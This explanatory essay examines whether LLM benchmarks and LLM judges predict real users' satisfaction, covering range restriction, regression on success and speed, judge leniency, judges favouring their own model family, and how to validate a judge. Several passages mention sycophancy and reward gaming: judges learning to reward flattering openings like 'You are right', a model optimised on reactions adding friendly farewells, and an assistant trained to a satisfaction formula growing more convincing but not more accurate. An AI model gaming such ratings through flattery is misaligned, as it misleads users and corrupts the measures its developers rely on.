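Chat products also adapt to their users, which most benchmarks ignore. For *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 people paste the same 13 prompts into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. In one example, answers recommended Tesla 93% of the time without user history and 35% of the time in users' accounts. The researchers also ran 514 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, with simulated user histories and profiles. Scores varied by about 3.7 points, the gap between first and fifth place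 on one leaderboard. They conclude that personalisation could completely reorder a ranking. That would happen only if personalisation affected some models more than others, and they tested only two models, but the variation is a good reason not to read much into a lead of one or two points.

### Why agreement weakens among similar models

A correlation usually falls when the models being compared have similar scores. This is called range restriction, and it can happen even if the benchmark works equally well for every model. The table shows six invented models.

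| Model | Benchmark score | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 3.2 |
| B | 60 | 3.4 |
| C | 70 | 3.8 |
| D | 84 | 4.1 |
| E | 86 | 4.2 |
| F | 88 | 4.0 |

Benchmark scores and user ratings have a correlation of 0.97 across all six models, but −0.5 among D, E and F alone. The overall trend is about 0.025 stars per benchmark point, which predicts a difference of almost a full star between A and F but only 0.1 stars between D and F, which are four points apart. Sampling error, reply speed or a slightly different group of users can easily outweigh a difference of 0.1 stars.

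If the trend is a straight line and ratings scatter around it equally at every score, the expected correlation in the narrower group is

narrow r = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Here r is the correlation in the full group, and u is the standard deviation of scores in the narrower group divided by that in the full group. If r = 0.8 and u = 0.5, the formula gives a correlation of 0.55 in the narrower group.

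In *Beyond Correlation* (2024), automatic measures of sound quality correlated less with listeners' opinions when the comparison covered only a narrow range of quality. Changing the set of models can even reverse a correlation. In *BenchScope* (2026), scores on a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark correlated at about 0.5 across 4,576 models, but at −0.64 across 188 better-known ones, largely because the two sets had different mixes of model sizes.

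An evaluator should therefore report the range of scores along with the correlation, and check whether the benchmark still separates the models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) dropped four benchmarks before comparing rankings because the best model on each was barely ahead of the middle one.

A benchmark that fails to rank three leading products by user satisfaction may still be useful, because comparing only top products can hide a correlation that exists across a wider range of models (range restriction). But the benchmark still doesn't help a buyer choose among those three.

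### Studies that found close agreement

Some studies have found that benchmark scores follow human judgements closely. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared 160 benchmark results with people's judgements of four Llama 2 chat models, which Meta released in 2023. More than 2,000 paid annotators compared the models' answers and conversations with those of GPT-3.5 on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer Llama) to 7 (strongly prefer GPT-3.5). At least three people judged each of about 13,000 comparisons.

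Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the annotators' preferences, but most correlations were negative for safety and for prompts designed to provoke harmful or dishonest answers. For language assistance and open questions, most were close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead into unsafe answers, or that the safety benchmarks may be poor.

However, each correlation is based on only four models, so even a correlation of 0.95 would have a 95% Fisher confidence interval from about −0.13 to nearly 1.

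The four models also came from one family and differed mainly in size, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). If larger models do better at almost everything, almost any benchmark will correlate with almost any human judgement. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes the same problem in correlations between unrelated benchmarks that have only five models in common, because the strongest model overall tends to lead on both. Schaeffer and colleagues' finding is good evidence that a much larger model from the same family will score higher and be more popular, but it only weakly supports the claim that one benchmark predicts popularity better than another.

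*Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lillepalu and Alumäe, 2025) tested a more varied set of 12 models from several companies. People compared pairs of unlabelled answers to open-ended questions in Estonian and chose the better one or called them equal. The share of comparisons a model won correlated at 0.86 with its accuracy on Estonian school exams, at 0.80 with its score on a test of word definitions, and at only 0.44 with its score on a news summary benchmark. That benchmark scored a summary by the words it shared with a reference summary, which may be a poor measure of its quality.

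The exam result is strong for a study of this kind, with a Fisher interval from about 0.56 to 0.96, but the correlation is weaker over a narrower range of scores. Calculated from the published scores and win rates, it is 0.84 across all 12 models and 0.40 across the eight with the best exam results. The formula for range restriction predicts a correlation of about 0.59 for those eight. The remaining difference could easily be chance, since the interval for eight models runs from −0.42 to 0.86. Among the eight, GPT-4o answered 90% of the exam questions correctly and won 54.5% of its comparisons, while Gemma 2 27B answered 76% correctly and won 64.2%.

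Neither study measured how satisfied people were when using the models for their own needs. The annotators compared answers side by side and mostly did not need the answers themselves. An answer that wins such a comparison could still annoy a user who had to wait a minute for it. The results do agree with the preference votes that Wang, Mo and colleagues collected for their benchmark of user intents. Across a wide range of models, people tend to prefer answers from those with higher scores.

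*SWE-Together* (2026) tested coding agents on 109 tasks taken from recorded sessions with real users, with a program simulating the user. Stronger agents generally succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections. This suggests that users would have a better experience with them, but no real user rated these agents, and the simulated user couldn't become impatient with a slow agent as a person might.

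### Explaining ratings by success, speed and effort

A single correlation can't show whether users disliked GPT-5's code or disliked waiting for it. An alternative is to use regression, which estimates how much each of several factors adds to a rating when the others stay the same. Researchers on spoken dialogue systems have done this since Walker and colleagues introduced *PARADISE* in 1997. Their formula is

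performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Here κ (kappa) measures task success, and each cᵢ measures a drawback for the user, such as the number of turns, the time taken or the number of errors. N puts every measure on the same scale by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The weights α and wᵢ come from a regression that predicts users' satisfaction ratings, so the ratings determine how much a delay counts against a success.

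To measure success, the evaluator first lists the details the system must find out. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) gives the example of a train timetable service, for which these would include the cities and the time of travel. Success is then measured by κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)), where P(A) is the share of details the system gets right and P(E) is the share it would get right by chance. If the system gets 90% right and would get 40% right by chance, κ is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83.

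*Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to an LLM. Programmers used GitHub Copilot to check whether a medical records system met legal privacy requirements, such as having procedures for creating passwords. Copilot often gave wrong answers. Its F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect result, was 0.38 for judging whether a requirement was met and 0.20 for finding the relevant code. The programmers nevertheless rated their agreement with its answers at 3.27 and 3.34 on a four-point scale.

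The researchers started with 21 possible predictors of satisfaction and removed the least significant one at a time until three remained. Long answers (−0.58) and more turns in which Copilot supplied information (−0.49) lowered satisfaction, while taking the initiative (+0.42) raised it. Task success was the last predictor they removed, with a p-value of 0.134. The researchers concluded that being correct did not drive satisfaction.

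This conclusion goes further than the data allow. The regression used only 32 dialogues, too few to choose reliably among 21 predictors, and a p-value of 0.134 doesn't show that success has no effect. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes an earlier application of PARADISE that used 544 dialogues. The researchers' measure of success also ranged up to 1.80, although κ can't exceed 1, so it is unclear what they removed. The number of turns in which Copilot supplied information correlated at 0.98 with total turns, so its negative weight may mean that users dislike getting too much information, as the researchers suggest, or just that conversations last longer when they go badly.

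With enough conversations and a few predictors chosen in advance, regression can reconcile a benchmark with ratings that seem to contradict it. Suppose a developer finds that

rating = 3.6 + 0.8 × success − 0.05 × minutes − 0.2 × corrections

where success is 1 if an independent check shows that the task was done and 0 if not. The table shows the averages for two invented models.

| | Model A | Model B | Effect on A's rating compared with B's |
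|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 80% | 70% | +0.08 |
| Minutes per task | 6 | 2 | −0.20 |
| Corrections by the user | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.10 |
| Predicted rating | 3.74 | 3.96 | −0.22 |

Model A's higher benchmark score accurately reflects that it completes more tasks, but users find model B more pleasant to work with. A's developer would probably improve satisfaction more by making the model faster than by raising its benchmark score another few points.

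The weights show associations, which may not be causal. Hard tasks take longer and fail more often, so the weight on minutes may partly reflect difficulty. Comparing models on randomly assigned tasks, or including task type in the regression, reduces this problem. A small weight on success may only mean that users didn't notice the failures. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues warn developers not to train an assistant to maximise their formula, because the assistant could become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

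Some evaluators choose the weights instead of estimating them. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replays recorded coding sessions with new agents and a simulated user. It multiplies the share of goals an agent meets by (real messages + 1) / (simulated messages + 1), where both counts exclude the user's opening request. If an agent meets 80% of the goals but needs five messages where the real user sent three, it scores 0.8 × 4/6, or 0.53. This method requires no ratings, but it assumes that every user minds extra messages equally.

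Kim and colleagues' results suggest that users differ. Among five recent models, the one that came first depended on how users gave their instructions, for example whether they supplied the details at the start. In a separate study, 16 people read replays of their own sessions with three agents, and 14 then changed their rankings of the agents. A developer with enough ratings can check for differences between users by estimating the weights separately for each group.

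Including the model itself as a predictor also helps. If users still rate B 0.2 stars higher than A after the regression accounts for success, time and corrections, something else is affecting the ratings. Before deciding that the benchmark is at fault, the developer can look at tone, flattery and what users had heard about each model.

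## Whether LLM judges can stand in for users

When an LLM judge produces the benchmark score, an evaluator can test the judge on individual answers instead of comparing whole models. For answers that users have already rated, the evaluator counts how often the judge's verdict matches the user's. This requires thousands of rated answers, but they can all come from one product.

### Predicting users' thumbs

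*UXBench* makes this comparison with logs from Yuanbao, an AI assistant run by the Chinese company Tencent. The researchers started with 38,331 disliked and 33,253 liked conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. For one of the benchmark's three tasks, they chose 1,000 liked and 1,000 disliked answers. A judge reads the conversation up to the answer and predicts whether the user was satisfied, so guessing would score 50%.

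| Judge | Liked answers approved | Disliked answers rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.1% | 61.5% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.0% | 65.1% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.6% | 49.3% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.7% | 11.6% | 55.6% |
| Judge trained on Yuanbao users' feedback | 82.1% | 72.4% | 77.2% |

All 26 general models in the test scored 20 to 88 points higher on liked answers than on disliked ones. The reasons for the dislikes may partly explain this gap. The main fault was long-windedness or repetition in about 34% of disliked answers, and an unfinished task in 25%. Factual errors, which the researchers suggest models are better at recognising, were the main fault in only 11%.

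Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 50.3% of the answers that users had disliked when it reasoned little, and 61.5% when it reasoned more. Asking the judge to work out what kind of user it had before giving a verdict raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 points across five models. Judges did worse when offered a "neutral" option, because they used it for many of the disliked answers.

The best LLM judges seem to predict users' verdicts about as well as experienced people do. Three customer-service professionals each tried to predict users' verdicts on 50 answers and were right 66%, 68% and 74% of the time, though with so few cases these figures could be off by 13 points. Unlike the LLM judges, the professionals weren't lenient, and they recognised 72% to 76% of the answers that users disliked.

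A judge would probably score below 75.3% on the full set of a product's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. LLMs helped filter the test cases by proposing a reason for each rating and scoring its credibility, which would tend to remove ratings that LLMs couldn't explain credibly. Users also rarely click. In a sample of 40,000 conversations, the researchers found 65 explicit dislikes (0.16%) but more than 10,000 repeated requests. The ratings themselves are therefore subject to selection bias too, and a judge that matched them perfectly might still misjudge users who never click.

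### What a lenient judge does to a score

Suppose a share θ of answers satisfy users, and the judge approves a share q₁ of those answers and rejects a share q₀ of the others. Then

approval rate = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

If one model satisfies 80% of its users and another satisfies 85%, a judge with Claude Opus 4.7's error rates would approve 79.0% and 81.5% of their answers, shrinking the five-point gap to 2.5 points. A judge with DeepSeek V3's error rates would approve 97.4% and 98.0%. Detecting the difference with 80% probability takes about 900 verdicts per model from users, 3,900 from the first judge, or 11,000 from the second.

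A lenient judge can also miss too many unhappy users. A company that used Claude Opus 4.7's verdicts to refer dissatisfied users to an employee would miss 38.5% of them. If 80% of the company's users were satisfied, about 41% of the users it referred would have been happy with the answer.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating q₁ and q₀ from a sample that people have labelled, then correcting the judge's score. Rearranging the formula gives

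θ = (approval rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the first model above, (0.790 + 0.615 − 1) / (0.615 + 0.891 − 1) gives the true 80%. The correction magnifies sampling error because the denominator is less than 1.

*Beyond Consensus* (2025) found the same bias outside Tencent's users, in LLM judges checking feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A correction based on a small set of human labels reduced the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback to 1.2%.

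### Judges that favour their own family

A single correction works only if the judge makes the same errors on every model's answers. UXBench used different judges to compare the same models' answers to 500 requests, and the choice of judge reversed the ranking of two models. GPT-5.1 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in 80.6% of the comparisons judged by GPT-5.2, but lost 83.8% of those judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro itself.

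The researchers call this self-preference, but not every judge showed it. Claude Opus 4.7 preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to its own in 74.2% of comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly preferred Claude Opus 4.7's answers to those of the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Model family alone can't explain these results. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research linking self-preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, as well as to which model family wrote it.

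Taking a majority vote among several LLM judges removes errors only if the judges make different ones. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in LLM answers, eight judges predicted which of two versions people preferred or whether they saw a tie. The majority vote was about as accurate as the best single judge, at 47.9% versus 48.1% in one comparison and 50.4% versus 50.3% in another.

### Learning from thumbs and then replacing them

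The trained judge in the UXBench table is Tencent's own model, Hunyuan 3, trained further on about 17,000 answers that users had liked or disliked. Its 1.9-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7 could be chance, but its advantage in detecting disliked answers is too large to be chance. It also approved fewer liked answers, so it may just be stricter.

A measure from signal detection theory, d′, separates strictness from the ability to tell the two kinds of answer apart:

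d′ = z(liked answers approved) + z(disliked answers rejected)

The function z converts a share to a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The trained judge's d′ is 1.51 and Claude Opus 4.7's is 1.52. This measure assumes that the judge's internal scores for liked and disliked answers follow normal curves of equal width. If so, training gave the judge a better cut-off than the best general model, but no better ability to tell liked answers from disliked ones. Training is still useful because the trained judge is probably much cheaper to run, and changing the instructions did not remove the general models' leniency.

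The researchers then used the trained judge in place of users to grade new answers from all 26 models to 4,900 requests on which the original answer had failed. The judge approved 57.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, the highest share of any model. Across 16 of the models, release date correlated at 0.52 with this estimate of user experience, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.85. Newer models probably did better by the judge's standard, but the relationship could be anywhere from almost nonexistent to strong. The interval also doesn't account for any bias in the judge, and no Yuanbao user rated these new answers.

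This method is circular because the judge learned from clicks on one assistant's answers, and the researchers then treated its verdicts on other models' answers as user experience. If annoyed users click more often, or if users reward flattery, the judge can learn these tendencies and pass them on to the ranking. The researchers noticed that replies opening with a direct "You are right" tended to do better than more formal apologies. Users may prefer that opening, but a sycophantic model would also use it.

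The judge's error rates don't seem to carry over to new material. In UXBench's third task, models reply to a user who has just complained, and the judge approved at most 12.8% of any model's replies, even though it approved 27.6% of the answers that users disliked in the first task. Putting 12.8% into the correction gives an impossible satisfaction rate of −27%. The judge must be much stricter with replies to complaints than with ordinary answers, and without user verdicts on these replies, we can't tell whether that strictness is justified.

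Five people with customer-service experience checked the judge, using 30 pairs of answers in each of three settings. In one setting, each pair contained one answer the judge had rated good and one it had rated bad, and on average the people preferred the good one 83.3% of the time. This is encouraging, but with only 30 pairs, the margin of error is roughly 13 points. The people were also outsiders, and outsiders had matched only about two thirds to three quarters of users' verdicts.

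The check also doesn't rule out favouritism towards Hunyuan. The trained judge placed Hunyuan 3 Preview 10th of 26 models, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro placed it 17th and 15th of 18. Tencent's users may like Hunyuan's style, or the judge may give higher scores to text similar to its own. Showing the answers to users would help determine which explanation is right.

Meta compared its judge with later user behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes the judge that predicted "Love" reactions across ten updates. Meta trained it on a million conversations and tested it on 5,000 later ones. Given one answer that had received a reaction and one that hadn't, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Because the ten updates were new models with real users, the comparison is not circular, at least for this one reaction. The judge was still poor at telling factual answers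 from non-factual ones. When Meta trained a model heavily on the judge's scores, Love reactions rose by 28%, but the share of replies containing "bye" also rose, from 0.7% to 2.8%, because users often reacted to friendly farewells.

Feedback also needs checking before a judge is trained on it. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) trained judges on 186,000 examples of feedback from WildChat conversations. Users had sometimes complained when a model correctly refused a request, so the researchers used an LLM to find these complaints and corrected 572 labels. With the corrections, their smaller judge chose a proper refusal over an unsafe answer in 90.4% of test cases, up from 28.5%. However, its accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer was the right choice, fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. Judges also did better when trained on feedback from ten times as many users, even with training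 sets of the same size.

### Faults that users notice and judges miss

Users can know about faults that an LLM judge doesn't find when it reads the answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took 1,000 real answers that users had criticised and asked a model to revise each one twice, once with the criticism and once without it. An LLM that could see the criticism checked whether each revision had dealt with it. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 89% of the problems when it was given the criticism and 70% when it wasn't. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

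Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the two revisions without seeing the criticism. In 215 cases, Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the problem only when it had the user's criticism. The judge preferred the fixed answer in 34% of these cases and the unfixed one in 63%, and called the rest ties. In the 274 such cases for Qwen3-8B, the judge preferred the fixed answer 54% of the time.

Those percentages are rough because an LLM decided what counted as fixed. When human annotators labelled 65 of the real revisions, their labels agreed only weakly with the LLM's (Cohen's kappa of 0.24). Some of the answers the LLM marked as unfixed may therefore have been fine.

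A second experiment gives firmer evidence because the researchers planted the errors themselves. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts deleted every account. Across this experiment, the human labels and the LLM's check agreed well (kappa = 0.81). In the 205 cases where Gemini 3 Flash needed feedback to fix the error, the judge preferred the fixed answer only 54.6% of the time.

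Yet the same judge chose correctly at least 96% of the time between an original answer and a copy that differed only in the planted error. The 205 cases were harder, since Gemini 3 Flash hadn't been able to fix them alone, and the two revisions also differed in many other ways. Revisions made without feedback focused more on style, and the researchers conclude that the judge favored this polish. An LLM judge may be especially unreliable on problems it can't solve itself. As the judge, Gemini 3 Flash was right 87.7% of the time on errors it could fix without help and 72.2% of the time on those it could fix only with feedback.

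The test with real answers used only the criticism that a model had classified as relevant to all users, which was about 48% of the total. Missing the other criticism wouldn't be a flaw in a judge, because it has no information about what those particular users wanted. A person who reviewed 165 of the model's classifications agreed with 86% of them.

### When users disagree with one another

*User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) measured disagreement among people and among LLM judges on the same answers. The study was presented at ACL, a language-processing conference, in July 2026. GPT-5 wrote one answer for each of 90 tasks involving private information, such as replying to an email. At least five of the 94 US participants rated each answer on questions about helpfulness and privacy, and five LLMs each rated it five times on the same questions.

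The participants often disagreed, with an agreement of 0.36 by Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like Cohen's kappa. The five LLMs agreed with one another at 0.78, and each agreed with its own repeated answers at 0.88 or more. But consistent judges can still be wrong about users. The LLMs' ratings correlated with participants' average ratings at only 0.24 to 0.34 for helpfulness, and at 0.07 (a small Mistral model) to 0.68 (GPT-5) for privacy.

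Wu and colleagues conclude that LLMs can't accurately estimate what users think in such situations. That conclusion is rather harsh for GPT-5 on privacy. If one participant's rating has a reliability of about 0.36, the average of five has a reliability of about 0.74, and the highest correlation any judge could be expected to reach is about 0.86. GPT-5's correlation of 0.68 is not far below that. The reliability figure is only approximate because it covers all the questions together, and two of the four privacy questions were about the situation rather than the answer. The helpfulness correlations may be low partly because the ratings varied little, with participants calling the answer helpful in 87% of cases.

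Some of the mismatch came from errors by the judges. In one task, someone asked for job-hunting tips and the answer instead described a friend's upcoming interview. Four of the five participants noticed, but all five LLMs called the answer helpful every time. Other mismatches were matters of opinion. For example, two participants found it acceptable for an email to contain a temporary password, while others objected. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation* (2025), which compared 13 LLMs with 677 people, also found that capturing a general sense of privacy can be very different from representing individual opinions.

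### How to check a judge

An evaluator who wants to use a judge in place of users can test it in five steps:

1. Hold out verdicts from real users. If the judge learned from user feedback, the test should use different users and later dates, not just different conversations. It should include answers from every model that the judge will compare, and some of the verdicts should come from randomly chosen users whom the evaluator asked, because those who click are unusual.
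2. Report the share of liked answers that the judge approves and the share of disliked answers that it rejects. Because dislikes are rare, they usually limit precision. If the judge rejects about 60% of them, 100 disliked answers give a margin of about 10 points and 400 give about 5.
3. Split both figures by intent and by model. If the judge rejects 70% of one model's disliked answers and 40% of another's, its ranking of the two is unreliable, and a single correction won't repair it.
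4. Have a second user rate some of the same answers, and compare the judge's agreement with the first user to the second user's. Both comparisons should have the same target. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) credits its judge with about two thirds of human agreement, based on a kappa of 0.48 with the majority vote and 0.724 between individual experts. But a majority vote is steadier than one expert's opinion, so the judge had an easier target.
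5. Repeat the test after any change to the judge. As *Dear Algo* (2026) argues, a validation applies to the whole instrument, including the model version, instructions, scale and cut-off.

The table shows invented results for a judge tested on equal numbers of liked and disliked answers.

| Intent | Liked answers approved | Disliked answers rejected | Judge agrees with the user | Second user agrees with the user |
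|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 92% | 68% | 80% | 90% |
| Advice | 90% | 42% | 66% | 67% |

On factual questions, the judge agrees with users about ten points less often than users agree with each other, so it could still improve. On advice, it already agrees with the user about as often as another user does, so higher overall agreement may not be realistic without information about the individual. But it approves 58% of the advice that users disliked. If the second users rejected about two thirds of that advice, the judge is too lenient, and the developer should try a stricter cut-off before using its scores to compare models.
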